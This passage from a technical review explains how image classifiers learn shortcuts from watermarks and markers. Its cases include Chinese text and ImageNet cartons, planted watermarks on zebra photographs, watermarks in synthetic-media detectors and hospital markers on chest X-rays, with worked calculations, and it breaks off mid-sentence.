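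Bykov and colleagues asked which of the other 999 classes respond to Chinese text. They made four copies of each of 998 ImageNet photographs and added seven random symbols to each copy, using Chinese characters in one, Latin characters in another, Hindi characters in the third and digits in the fourth. The Chinese text was about 210 pixels long, nearly the full width of the image, so its random position varied mainly vertically. They ran all the images through 20 trained networks and recorded the logit of every class.

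For each class, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked image has a higher logit than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A value of 0.5 means that the logit does not distinguish the two sets, 1 means that every marked image scores higher than every unmarked one, and 0 means the reverse. If the logits follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$ and the text raises them all by $\delta$, then

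$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rise of one $\sigma$ gives 0.76 and a rise of two gives 0.92. A rise of a tenth of $\sigma$ gives only 0.53, even if it occurs in every single image, so a high AUROC requires a substantial effect.

Chinese text had much higher values than the other scripts. The classes that responded most to the other scripts included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is part of the object. For Chinese, they included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no particular connection with writing. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese text. One likely reason is that other classes also have watermarked training photographs, as *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* points out, and wholesalers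 advertise goods such as brooms and aprons online.

A class can be sensitive to the text without being the class the network predicts for images that contain it. If the text raised 285 logits by the same amount, the order among those classes would not change. AUROC also doesn't measure whether a class ever has the highest logit.

Bykov and colleagues found classes that respond to the absence of Chinese text as well, with an AUROC far below 0.5. They offer no explanation, but the training rule provides one. The gradient for the weight between class $c$ and channel $k$ is $(P_c - y_c)\,p_k$. Added up over all classes, this gives

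$$\sum_c (P_c - y_c)\,p_k = (1 - 1)\,p_k = 0,$$

because the probabilities add up to one and so do the labels. Whatever weight one class gains on a channel that detects Chinese characters, the other classes together must lose. Each marked carton lowers a class's weight in proportion to the probability that the network wrongly gives that class, so the classes it most often confuses with cartons should lose the most. This holds for any softmax classifier with a linear last layer, with or without average pooling.

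Other watermarks in ImageNet affect other classes. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a method that makes small changes to a photograph until the classifier predicts a chosen class. Applying it to the apple class "granny smith" revealed that the classifier associated the class with the watermark of the picture agency iStockphoto. Watermarks occur in several ImageNet classes, but this type seems to be common only among the apples. Adding it to test images lowered precision for apples, because the classifier labelled other objects as apples, but left recall unchanged. Per-class accuracy for apples would therefore not have revealed the problem. The watermark also lowered accuracy on other classes because its lines resemble a bow, a safety pin or a reel.

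*SLANT* criticizes Bykov and colleagues' method because it could measure these effects only for text they had decided to test. *SLANT* searches for logos more generally, including company brands, advertisements for events and graphic signs.

### What the networks show about pooling

Bykov and colleagues tested 20 networks. Thirteen are convolutional networks that end in GAP and a linear head, five (AlexNet and four versions of VGG) flatten their final feature maps, and two are transformers. Nearly all 20 had classes that were sensitive to Chinese text. Anders and colleagues found the carton shortcut in VGG-16, which has no GAP, so a network can learn the shortcut without average pooling.

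It is unclear whether GAP makes the effect larger. Bykov and colleagues name DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet as networks with final features that separate marked from unmarked images almost perfectly. All three use GAP, but so do most of the networks tested, and three picked at random from those tested would all use GAP about a quarter of the time. AlexNet and VGG, which don't use GAP, are also older and differ from the others in depth, normalisation and number of parameters.

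The random placement of the text could also favour GAP networks. In the carton photographs, the characters are usually in the centre, so a flattened network may miss them near the top or bottom edge. Higher sensitivity in this test could therefore reflect tolerance for position rather than a stronger link between the text and the class.

Li and colleagues tested seven ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. The ImageNet-W Gap ranges from −14.8 to −26.7 and the Carton Gap from +22 to +52, so both can vary considerably even when the pooling stays the same. The standard ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 differ by 18 points in the ImageNet-W Gap but by only three cartons in the Carton Gap. Comparing two such models doesn't show how much of either difference is due to pooling.

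A fair comparison would change only the pooling in a network and keep everything else fixed. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) does something close to this, though not for watermarks. It compares the original VGG-16 with three versions that include GAP, using ImageNet photographs shifted away from the centre. As the shift increased, accuracy fell faster in the original than in two of the GAP versions. Testing the same networks with Chinese text in several positions would show whether GAP strengthens the carton cue or only lets it work in more places. The GAP versions also have fewer parameters, which would complicate the comparison, as it did in Koffas and colleagues' experiments with planted triggers.

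### Remedies tested on the carton cue

Li and colleagues tried several remedies on ResNet-50, retraining only the last layer and leaving the feature maps unchanged. The most direct remedy is *watermark augmentation*, which adds random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters to training images of all classes, in varying sizes and positions. The text then appears with every class, as in the variant of the small worked example where the pushes on the carton weight cancel.

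| How the last layer was trained | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.39 | −25.40 | +30 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.32 | −5.78 | +14 |
| Last layer ensemble | 76.25 | −6.18 | +10 |
| Texture augmentation | 75.94 | −25.93 | +36 |
| Background augmentation | 76.03 | −25.01 | +36 |
| EIIL | 71.55 | −33.48 | +24 |

Watermark augmentation removes more than three quarters of the ImageNet-W Gap and barely reduces accuracy on clean images. The remaining 5.8 points are about the same as the accuracy the untreated network loses when Latin letters are added, so most of the damage specific to Chinese text seems to be gone. The classification of seven cartons still depends on the mark, perhaps partly because the training set also included the original images, in which the text still predicts "carton". The method works only for a cue the developer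 already knows about, and here the training text resembled the test text.

The *last layer ensemble* aims to reduce several cues at once. It trains four last layers on the same features, one each on original images, images with added watermarks, images with altered texture and images with replaced backgrounds. A fifth layer estimates the probability $P(d \mid x)$ that image $x$ has alteration $d$, and the final logit is a weighted sum of the four:

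$$z_c = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_c^{(d)} .$$

The ensemble handles the watermark about as well as watermark augmentation does, and it handles other cues better. For example, replacing the background of test images with that of another class lowers accuracy by 3.8 points instead of 5.2, whereas watermark augmentation alone made the drop slightly larger. Most of the ensemble's benefit depends on how its four layers are weighted. When Li and colleagues took a plain average of the layers, the ImageNet-W Gap was −17.8 and the Carton Gap +36, which is worse than a single layer trained on all the altered images (−6.7 and +18).

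The ensemble also helped vision transformers pretrained with MAE, a method that trains a model to fill in hidden parts of images. In ViT-B/16, the Carton Gap fell from +24 to +6. In the much larger ViT-H/14, it fell only from +30 to +28, although the ImageNet-W Gap shrank from −3.5 to −1.1.

### When fixing one cue worsens another

Li and colleagues named their paper after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole because remedies for one cue often strengthened another. Texture augmentation repaints training photographs in the style of other images, which preserves the shapes of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them stand out more. Background augmentation replaces everything around the object, but the watermark remains because it lies on the carton. Both methods raised the Carton Gap from +30 to +36.

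That is a difference of three photographs. Retraining the last layer in the standard way had already changed the Carton Gap from +40 to +30, so these two results are weak evidence. A ResNet-50 trained from the start on repainted images had a Carton Gap of +52, a larger difference, but its clean accuracy was only 60% and its ImageNet-W Gap was smaller than the standard network's. EIIL, which uses the behaviour of a briefly trained network to guess which training images contain a spurious cue, increased the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-W by eight points. This result is less likely to be noise because it was measured on 50,000 images, though EIIL's Carton Gap fell.

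Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a mathematical account of how such a trade-off can arise. In a simplified linear model, each cue that agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training images adds or subtracts $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, depending on whether it points to the right class. Suppose the object is right 90% of the time, the background 80% and the watermark 96%. Their contributions are 2.20, 1.39 and 3.18. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is

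$$2.20 + 1.39 - 3.18 = 0.41,$$

and the model is right. A remedy that makes it ignore the background changes the total to 2.20 − 3.18 = −0.98, and it is now wrong. Its weight on the watermark has not changed. The background had been helping to outvote the watermark, and that help is gone.

The total still improves in the worst case, when background and watermark both mislead, rising from −2.37 to −0.98. If the remedy had removed the watermark instead, the lowest possible total would be 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, and the model would classify correctly in every combination without any change to its use of the background. Alavi proves that the worst case never gets worse in this model as a remedy covers more cues, though accuracy on particular groups of images can fall. The theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in simulations, and deep networks also showed the predicted pattern.

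The proof assumes that a remedy alters every training image. Alavi shows that if some images remain unaltered, the model keeps some weight on the cue. This supports the explanation above for why the classification of seven cartons still depended on the watermark after watermark augmentation.

### Leaving out the sensitive features

Many developers reuse an ImageNet network for a new task by keeping its features and training a new last layer. The new classifier may inherit the channels that detect Chinese text. Bykov and colleagues propose leaving these channels out. They ranked the final features of DenseNet-161 by how well each separates marked from unmarked images, whether it responds to the text or to its absence. They then trained new last layers on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, leaving out more of the top-ranked features each time.

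Leaving out just 0.5% of the features, about 11 of 2,208, significantly reduced the new classes' sensitivity to Chinese text, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. The method takes little effort, since it needs marked photographs to rank the features but no altered training images. Because it scores each feature separately, it could miss features that each respond weakly to the text but together reveal it. The experiment also doesn't show whether leaving out features would fix the carton class, because for that class the last layer learns from photographs in which the text predicts the label.

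### Newer models

The ImageNet-W results from 2022 and 2023 cover models of that time, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models. Papers on newer models don't always include a comparable test. *DINOv3* (2025), for instance, reports its model's robustness to drawings, sketches, unusual photographs and image corruption, but not to an added watermark.

*SwordBench* (2026) uses a ten-class variant of ImageNet-W in which the added text is a class name. During training, each image carries the name of its own class, so the classifier learns to rely on the text. At test time, each image carries the name of a wrong class. The results suggest that DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, is less sensitive to such text than CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images with captions. Models trained with captions can recognize the meaning of class names, so this test measures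 a different effect from that of the carton watermark. It also focuses on combinations of class and text that significantly lowered accuracy, so its figures are not comparable with the gaps above.

*MiMu* (2025) compares the effects of backgrounds and planted watermarks on transformers trained on nine broad ImageNet classes. Misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy more than misleading watermarks did. When both were misleading, accuracy was often between the results for each alone. In Alavi's model and in Li and colleagues' composite car images, by contrast, two misleading cues do more harm than either alone.

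## Watermarks planted on zebra photographs at controlled rates

An experimenter who plants a watermark decides which training images carry it and can train a second network on the same photographs without it. If only the first network associates the mark with the class, it learned this from the planted images. In ImageNet, nobody controlled how many carton photographs carried Chinese characters, so researchers had to infer from test results how much the networks relied on them. Planting also allows a fair test of methods that search for shortcuts, because the experimenter knows what they should find. The network may not use the mark, so experimenters still have to measure its effect, as they would for a natural cue.

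### Choosing the class and the share

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, planted watermarks on photographs of zebras but not of horses, and varied the share $r$ of zebra photographs that were marked. With equal numbers of zebra and horse photographs, a classifier that labelled every marked image "zebra" and every other image "horse" would get all the horses and a share $r$ of the zebras right, so its accuracy would be $(1+r)/2$.

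With this recipe, a mark always means "zebra". A missing mark is only weak evidence for "horse" at low rates, because most zebras lack the mark too. The share of horses among the unmarked images is

$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

| Zebras with a mark | Accuracy from the mark alone | Horses among unmarked images |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 57.5% | 54% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 57% |
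| 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even when half of the zebras have a watermark, three quarters of all training images have none, and a third of those show zebras. The network has to learn what a zebra looks like to classify the unmarked images, which is unnecessary only when every zebra has a mark.

An experimenter can also mark both classes at different rates. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a logo on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. A classifier that used only the logo would be right 80% of the time, the same accuracy as if 60% of zebras and no horses were marked. But when both classes are marked, neither the logo nor its absence identifies the class with certainty, so the animal's appearance remains useful in every image.

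### Choosing how the mark looks

A larger or more opaque mark is easier to detect, but it also hides more of the object, which makes a fall in accuracy harder to interpret.

A fixed position makes the watermark easier for a flattened head to learn but, in the worked example, not for a GAP head. Fixed text gives the network a single pattern to learn. If the text varies, the network has to learn something the marks share, such as their colour or stroke width, and Marty and colleagues' experiments with banks of random patterns suggest that this takes more training images.

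In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) planted marks to let people publish photographs that others could look at but not use to train a classifier. They gave each class a number and wrote it across the class's images in handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 got a 0, and Pembroke corgis in ImageNet got 263. They picked new handwritten examples of the digits for each image, because marks that vary in shape are harder to remove.

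They blend the digits into an image $x$ with

$$x' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)\,M x + (1-M)\,x .$$

$M$ is 1 at pixels under the mark and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid white). If black is 0 and white is 1, a dark pixel of 0.2 under a mark with $\alpha = 0.5$ becomes

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.6 .$$

The same pixel outside the mark stays at 0.2. A bright pixel of 0.9 under the mark rises only to 0.95, because the formula adds $\alpha(1-x)$ to each covered pixel. White lettering therefore stands out on a zebra's black stripes and nearly disappears on the white ones. It also halves the contrast between the stripes it covers, from 0.7 to 0.35 for these two pixels. Clark and colleagues describe their blending differently, but it is the same formula with an opacity of 0.6 to 0.8 across the logo.

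Evtimov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images marked with half-transparent digits. It classified fewer than 40% of clean test images correctly, compared with over 70% after training on unaltered images. On ImageNet, its accuracy was below 30%, compared with over 50%. In another test, they set an average of only 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to full brightness, in a fixed pattern for each class, and accuracy on clean images was at most 40%.

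### The zebra and horse experiment

Hinns and Martens took both classes from ImageNet. They placed each watermark in a random corner of a zebra photograph, shifted slightly from the exact corner. They varied the text but kept its colour and size fixed. They then made several training sets with different shares of marked zebras and trained a network on each.

The paper describes the network only as convolutional, without specifying its layers or head. The experiment therefore shows how a shortcut depends on the share of marked images, but not whether average pooling contributes to it.

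The researchers tested each network on clean and watermarked versions of the same images. Although they call the second set fully watermarked, the results imply that only the zebra photographs in it had the mark. At the highest rate, the network scored 100% on this set by relying on the mark. If the horse photographs had also had it, the network would have classified them as zebras and scored 50%.

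Accuracy stayed fairly stable until a quarter of the training zebras had a watermark. At that rate, the network scored 3.6 percentage points higher on the watermarked test set than on the clean one. The gap grew at higher rates and eventually reached 50 points, when the network classified every clean image as a horse.

The per-class figures for that last network follow from this description. The table's first two rows give Hinns and Martens' results by class. The other two show what the same behaviour would produce if horses also carried the mark.

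| Test images with the mark | Zebra recall | Horse recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Zebras only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Horses only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network labels every clean image a horse, so its overall accuracy is 50%, with every horse right and every zebra wrong. Random guessing would have a similar overall accuracy but would get about half of each class right. The network's perfect recall on horses is no evidence that it can recognise a horse, because it would give any unmarked picture the same label.

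Overall accuracy also understates the smaller gap. The horse photographs are identical in the two test sets, so the network classifies them the same way and the whole difference comes from the zebras. With equal numbers of test images in each class, a 3.6-point gap in overall accuracy is a 7.2-point gap in zebra recall, so the network misclassified about one more zebra in every 14 when the mark was absent.

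A developer without a clean test set would see even less of the watermark's effect. If a quarter of the test zebras had a mark, as in training, overall accuracy would be only about 0.25 × 3.6 = 0.9 points higher than on clean images.

### Why accuracy responds late

A mark changes accuracy only if it changes the predicted class. Suppose a zebra's stripes put the "zebra" logit 4 above the "horse" logit, and the mark adds another 3. The difference is 7 with the mark and 4 without it, so the network predicts "zebra" either way. Accuracy on this image therefore doesn't show that the network relies on the mark, even though the same 3 points could change the prediction for a less obvious photograph.

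A tester who can read the logits could compare them on the clean and watermarked versions of each image, and would see the mark's contribution of 3 in every photograph. Li and colleagues similarly measured how much Chinese text raised the probability of "carton". For the zebra photographs, probabilities are less sensitive than logits because the network already assigns "zebra" a probability of 98% without the mark.

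The accuracies do not prove Hinns and Martens's conclusion that the network with the 50-point gap had learned nothing but the watermark. Suppose the zebra logit minus the horse logit starts at −3, stripes add 1 and the watermark adds 6. A marked zebra then scores 4, a clean zebra −2 and a clean horse −3. The network would call every clean image a horse, as in the experiment, but it would score clean zebras higher than clean horses because it had learned the stripes and given them too little weight.

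### Segment attribution tables

Hinns and Martens ran this experiment to test *segment attribution tables*, their method for summarising many attribution maps. The tables sort relevance by what it falls on. SpRAy sorts maps largely by where the relevance lies, so Hinns and Martens expect it to split the maps of a watermark that moves between corners into several groups.

The method starts with an attribution map for each test image. In the zebra experiment, Hinns and Martens computed the maps with the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. A separate program, DINO-X, then outlined named parts of the picture, called *segments*, such as the eyes, mane and hooves. For each segment $S_i$, the method averages the attribution $A$ over its pixels:

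$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{(x,y)\in S_i} A_{x,y} .$$

It ranks the segments by the absolute value of this mean, largest first. For example, if a watermark covers four pixels with attributions of 3, 2, 4 and 3, its mean is 3. A mane that covers ten pixels with a total attribution of 15 has a mean of 1.5, so it ranks below the watermark. A patch of grass with equal amounts of positive and negative attribution has a mean near zero and comes last.

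The final step combines the tables of all images. *Relative aggregation* averages a segment's attribution only over the images that contain it, while *absolute aggregation* counts it as zero in the others. If 20 of 100 images have a watermark with a mean attribution of 0.01, the relative figure is 0.01 and the absolute figure is 0.002. Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding a rare cue. In one of Hinns and Martens' relative tables, the watermark has a mean attribution of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

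The watermark stood out in these tables once about 15% of the training zebras had one, a rate well below the point where accuracy changed much. Its average rank was about 2.3 at a rate of 25% and about 1.5 at the highest rate. The eyes also ranked high throughout, which suggests that the networks learned features of the animals as well as the mark. In PASCAL VOC, about a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, which is within the range of rates where the watermark stood out in these tables but accuracy was stable.

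The early signal is partly a result of ranking segments by mean attribution. In the small GAP network from the worked example, the mark and the object contribute equally to the logit if the head gives them equal weights, but the mark's mean attribution per cell is eight times the object's. A high rank therefore shows that a segment's evidence is concentrated, not that the segment decides the prediction. The tables also record each segment's total attribution, which would be equal for the mark and the object in this example.

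Clark and colleagues found that conspicuous marks receive attribution even in networks trained without them, so a high rank does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut. The change in rank as marks become more common in the training images is better evidence, because all the networks were tested on the same marked images.

The test was also easier than a search for an unknown cue. Hinns and Martens gave DINO-X a list of twelve segments to look for, with "watermark" in place of "neck". They built every table from the watermarked test set, so only the training data contained the mark at a low rate. A tester with a natural dataset might have few marked images and no reason to put watermarks on the list.

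### A mark on both classes

Clark and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs includes two controls that the zebra experiment lacks. They trained one set of networks with the logo mostly on dogs, another with the logo on half of each class, and a third without the logo. The first two training sets contain the same number of images with the logo and differ only in how those images are divided between cats and dogs. The networks were small, with three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, so they did not use GAP.

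The table shows how well the networks separate the classes, measured by AUROC in percent. AUROC here is the chance that a random dog image gets a higher dog score than a random cat image.

| Logo in training | Tested with logo mostly on dogs | Tested with logo on half of each class | Tested without logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
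| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained with the logo mostly on dogs lose 13 points when it appears equally often on both animals. The networks in the second row lose almost nothing in any test, although they saw the logo just as often in training. The loss therefore comes from the logo's pairing with dogs, not from its presence. The third row shows that an unfamiliar logo can do some harm by itself.

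Removing the logo from every test image lowers the first networks' AUROC by only six points, less than half the drop from spreading the logo evenly. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, which can stay the same if every image loses the same cue. With the invented logits from the zebra example, every unmarked zebra scores −2 and every unmarked horse −3, so the AUROC on unmarked images is 100% even though the network classifies them all as horses and its recall for zebras is zero. If half of each class is marked, a marked horse scores 3, higher than an unmarked zebra. One zebra-horse pair in four has this combination, so the AUROC falls to 75%.

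Moving the logo to a random position in each image changed the results little. The networks trained with the logo mostly on dog images scored 91.8%, 79.3% and 86.9% in the three tests, so their fully connected layers evidently did not prevent them from learning a mark whose position varied.

### Provenance watermarks as a planted cue

Companies now have policies of marking AI-generated images with a *provenance watermark*, a visible or hidden signal that identifies generated content. Google marks all its AI-generated images, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). In the training data for a detector that distinguishes generated images from real ones, such marks appear only on the generated class, like the watermarks on the zebra photographs.

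In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two detectors of synthetic speech on the same recordings, but for one of them they added an inaudible watermark to every synthetic clip. That detector made almost no errors when the synthetic test clips had the watermark. Without it, the detector missed 80% of them, compared with 37% for the detector trained without watermarks. When genuine clips had the watermark instead, the watermark-trained detector labelled 58% of them as fake, compared with 0.3%. Two other types of detector showed the same pattern.

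A commercial detector of synthetic speech had only partly learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Adding the watermark to 100 genuine English clips raised the number it classified as fake from 4 to 13, and its maker confirmed that the training data included much watermarked synthetic speech. But the detector still detected nearly all synthetic clips without the watermark, so testing only those clips would have missed the problem. The zebra experiment could miss the same kind of problem because none of its test horses carried the watermark.

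Müller and Debus removed the shortcut by training on clean and watermarked copies of every clip, genuine and synthetic. Watermarking genuine speech then changed the false-alarm rate by less than one point. Watermark augmentation for cartons and Clark and colleagues' balanced training set use the same principle.

In the closest visual counterpart, *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested ten detectors of generated video on generated clips with visible watermarks and real clips without them. Removing the watermarks lowered the share of generated clips that the detectors caught by 3.7 to 9.4 points. Adding a watermark from the video generator Sora 2 to real clips lowered accuracy on them by 2.6 to 9.0 points for nine detectors and raised it slightly for the tenth. As a control, Wang and colleagues applied the removal tool to an unmarked area of the same size, which changed accuracy by at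 most two points.

The evidence for a learned shortcut is weaker than in the speech study, which compared detectors trained with and without the watermark. One of the ten video detectors, D3, requires no training, yet it lost 6.6 points when the watermarks were removed. It can't have learned to associate watermarks with generated video, so its loss must have another cause, such as the watermark's effect on the frame-to-frame changes it measures. However, training with altered watermarks recovered three to four points, which suggests that the trained detectors relied on watermarks to some extent.

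The evidence for still images is less direct. *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?* (2024) found that hidden watermarks made existing detectors more likely to accept forged images as real. This is the opposite of the shortcut in speech, and it shows how an unfamiliar mark affects a detector, not what a detector learns from marked training images. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini to identify images it had generated. Cropping out the visible logo lowered its success rate from 100% to 90%, but Gemini identified every image from which both the logo and the hidden watermark had been removed, so neither was necessary.

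*Stay-Positive* (2025) describes a related shortcut in still images, caused by compression. The training set for some fake-image detectors included real photographs stored in the WebP format. The detectors could learn to use traces of WebP compression as a sign that an image was real and their absence as a sign that it was fake, much as the zebra network used a missing watermark as a sign of a horse.

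Hidden watermarks are also becoming more common in images that may end up in training sets. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) looked for SynthID, a hidden Google watermark that OpenAI had begun to use, and found it in 36 of 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and none of 200 real images. The zebra networks' accuracy barely changed at that rate (18%), although a hidden watermark may be harder to learn than printed text.

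## Markers printed on chest X-rays

Most chest X-rays show an L or an R to mark the patient's left or right side. The letter may be the white imprint of a metal token that a technician placed in the corner of the field of view, or it may be text on the stored image, sometimes with a note that the scanner was portable. The style of these *laterality markers* differs between hospitals, so a marker can reveal where an X-ray was taken. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, the first hospital's marker also predicts pneumonia. A network that learns this association can miss pneumonia, or falsely report it, in patients at other hospitals.

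### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai ones. They used X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana only for testing.

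Zech and colleagues used DenseNet-121. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) confirms that this network averages its final feature maps into 1,024 pooled features. Zech and colleagues added a layer of 15 units after the pooling, but the formula for their maps treats everything after the pooling as one linear head. Their model is therefore close to the GAP design described at the start.

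The table shows the AUROC, computed over pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. The last row is for a rule that ignores the image and scores every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
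| Hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The network trained on both hospitals looks excellent on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it is no better than a network trained there alone. Its advantage comes from comparisons between hospitals. If the test X-rays have the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, 18.5% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC consist of two Mount Sinai X-rays and 6.7% of two NIH ones. The other 74.8% mix the hospitals, nearly always with the pneumonia case from Mount Sinai. The AUROC $c$ on these mixed pairs follows from

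$$0.931 = 0.185 \times 0.805 + 0.067 \times 0.733 + 0.748\,c ,$$

which gives $c \approx 0.98$. The network orders almost all the mixed pairs correctly, and for most of them it only needs to know the hospital.

The network scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network, although its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 there is often taken as a failure. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled score of 0.931 overstated how well the network recognises pneumonia at any one hospital.

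### Finding the hospital in the image

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The images clearly contain information about their origin, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network uses it.

Zech and colleagues then used 7 by 7 class-score maps to find which parts of an X-ray revealed its hospital, converting the local logits in each cell into probabilities. The corners contributed especially strongly, and maps of individual X-rays highlighted the metal token. But on 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% probability. The researchers conclude that the network did not need the token, since differences in image processing or compression could also reveal the hospital.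 The wide receptive fields of deep networks weaken this conclusion somewhat, because a cell in the middle of the grid may still respond to a token in the corner.

The best evidence that the pneumonia network itself used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases in the training data. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

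| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks scored on X-rays from the same two hospitals. On X-rays from Indiana, they scored lower than the balanced network, although the confidence intervals overlap. These results show that the networks used information about the hospital, but not which image feature provided it. Zech and colleagues did not retest the pneumonia network with the tokens removed, so retellings that say it diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital's watermark go beyond the evidence.

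### COVID-19 cases from a separate source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis, so DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

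DeGrave and colleagues reproduced the approach with DenseNet-121, this time with a single linear layer directly after the pooling. Their first dataset combined 112,120 NIH X-rays without COVID-19 with a collection of 408 images, mostly from scientific publications, that supplied the COVID-19 cases. In the second, both kinds of X-ray came from the region of Valencia in Spain, but from two separate collections. They tested each network on new X-rays from its own dataset and on the other dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, so taking both classes from one region had not solved the problem.

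The gap persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because patients in published images have more visible disease. It also persisted with AlexNet, which flattens its feature maps, so average pooling was not necessary for the failure.

### Swapping the markers

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted laterality markers, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. These maps suggested which features to test.

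DeGrave and colleagues also trained a *generative adversarial network* to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease does, but also often added or removed markers. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations included features the classifiers used. Because the lungs and markers changed together, however, the result does not show how much the markers mattered.

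In a more specific test, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in *log odds*, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. In a network with one yes-or-no output per disease, the log odds are the disease's logit.

| X-ray | Log odds, own marker | Log odds, other marker | Probability, own marker | Probability, other marker |
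|---|---|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19 | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Without COVID-19 | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |

The marker alone raised the negative X-ray's predicted probability of being positive from about one in a million to almost 50%, but neither probability crossed 50%, so the predicted classes stayed the same.

As a control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only about four raised the negative X-ray's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised its log odds by about 6.5. These edits are the most direct evidence that the network used the markers and the patient's position, but they were made to individual X-rays and do not measure the average effect.

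In a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### One symbol for each finding

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, added marks of known strength to chest X-rays, using a different symbol for each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and tested on 234 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection.

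They altered each training image with a probability of 0.9. An altered image received the correct symbols, those of all the findings it showed, with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it received the symbols of all the findings it did not show. A given finding's symbol therefore appears on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images with that finding and on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of those without. A classifier that checked only for this symbol would have an AUROC of

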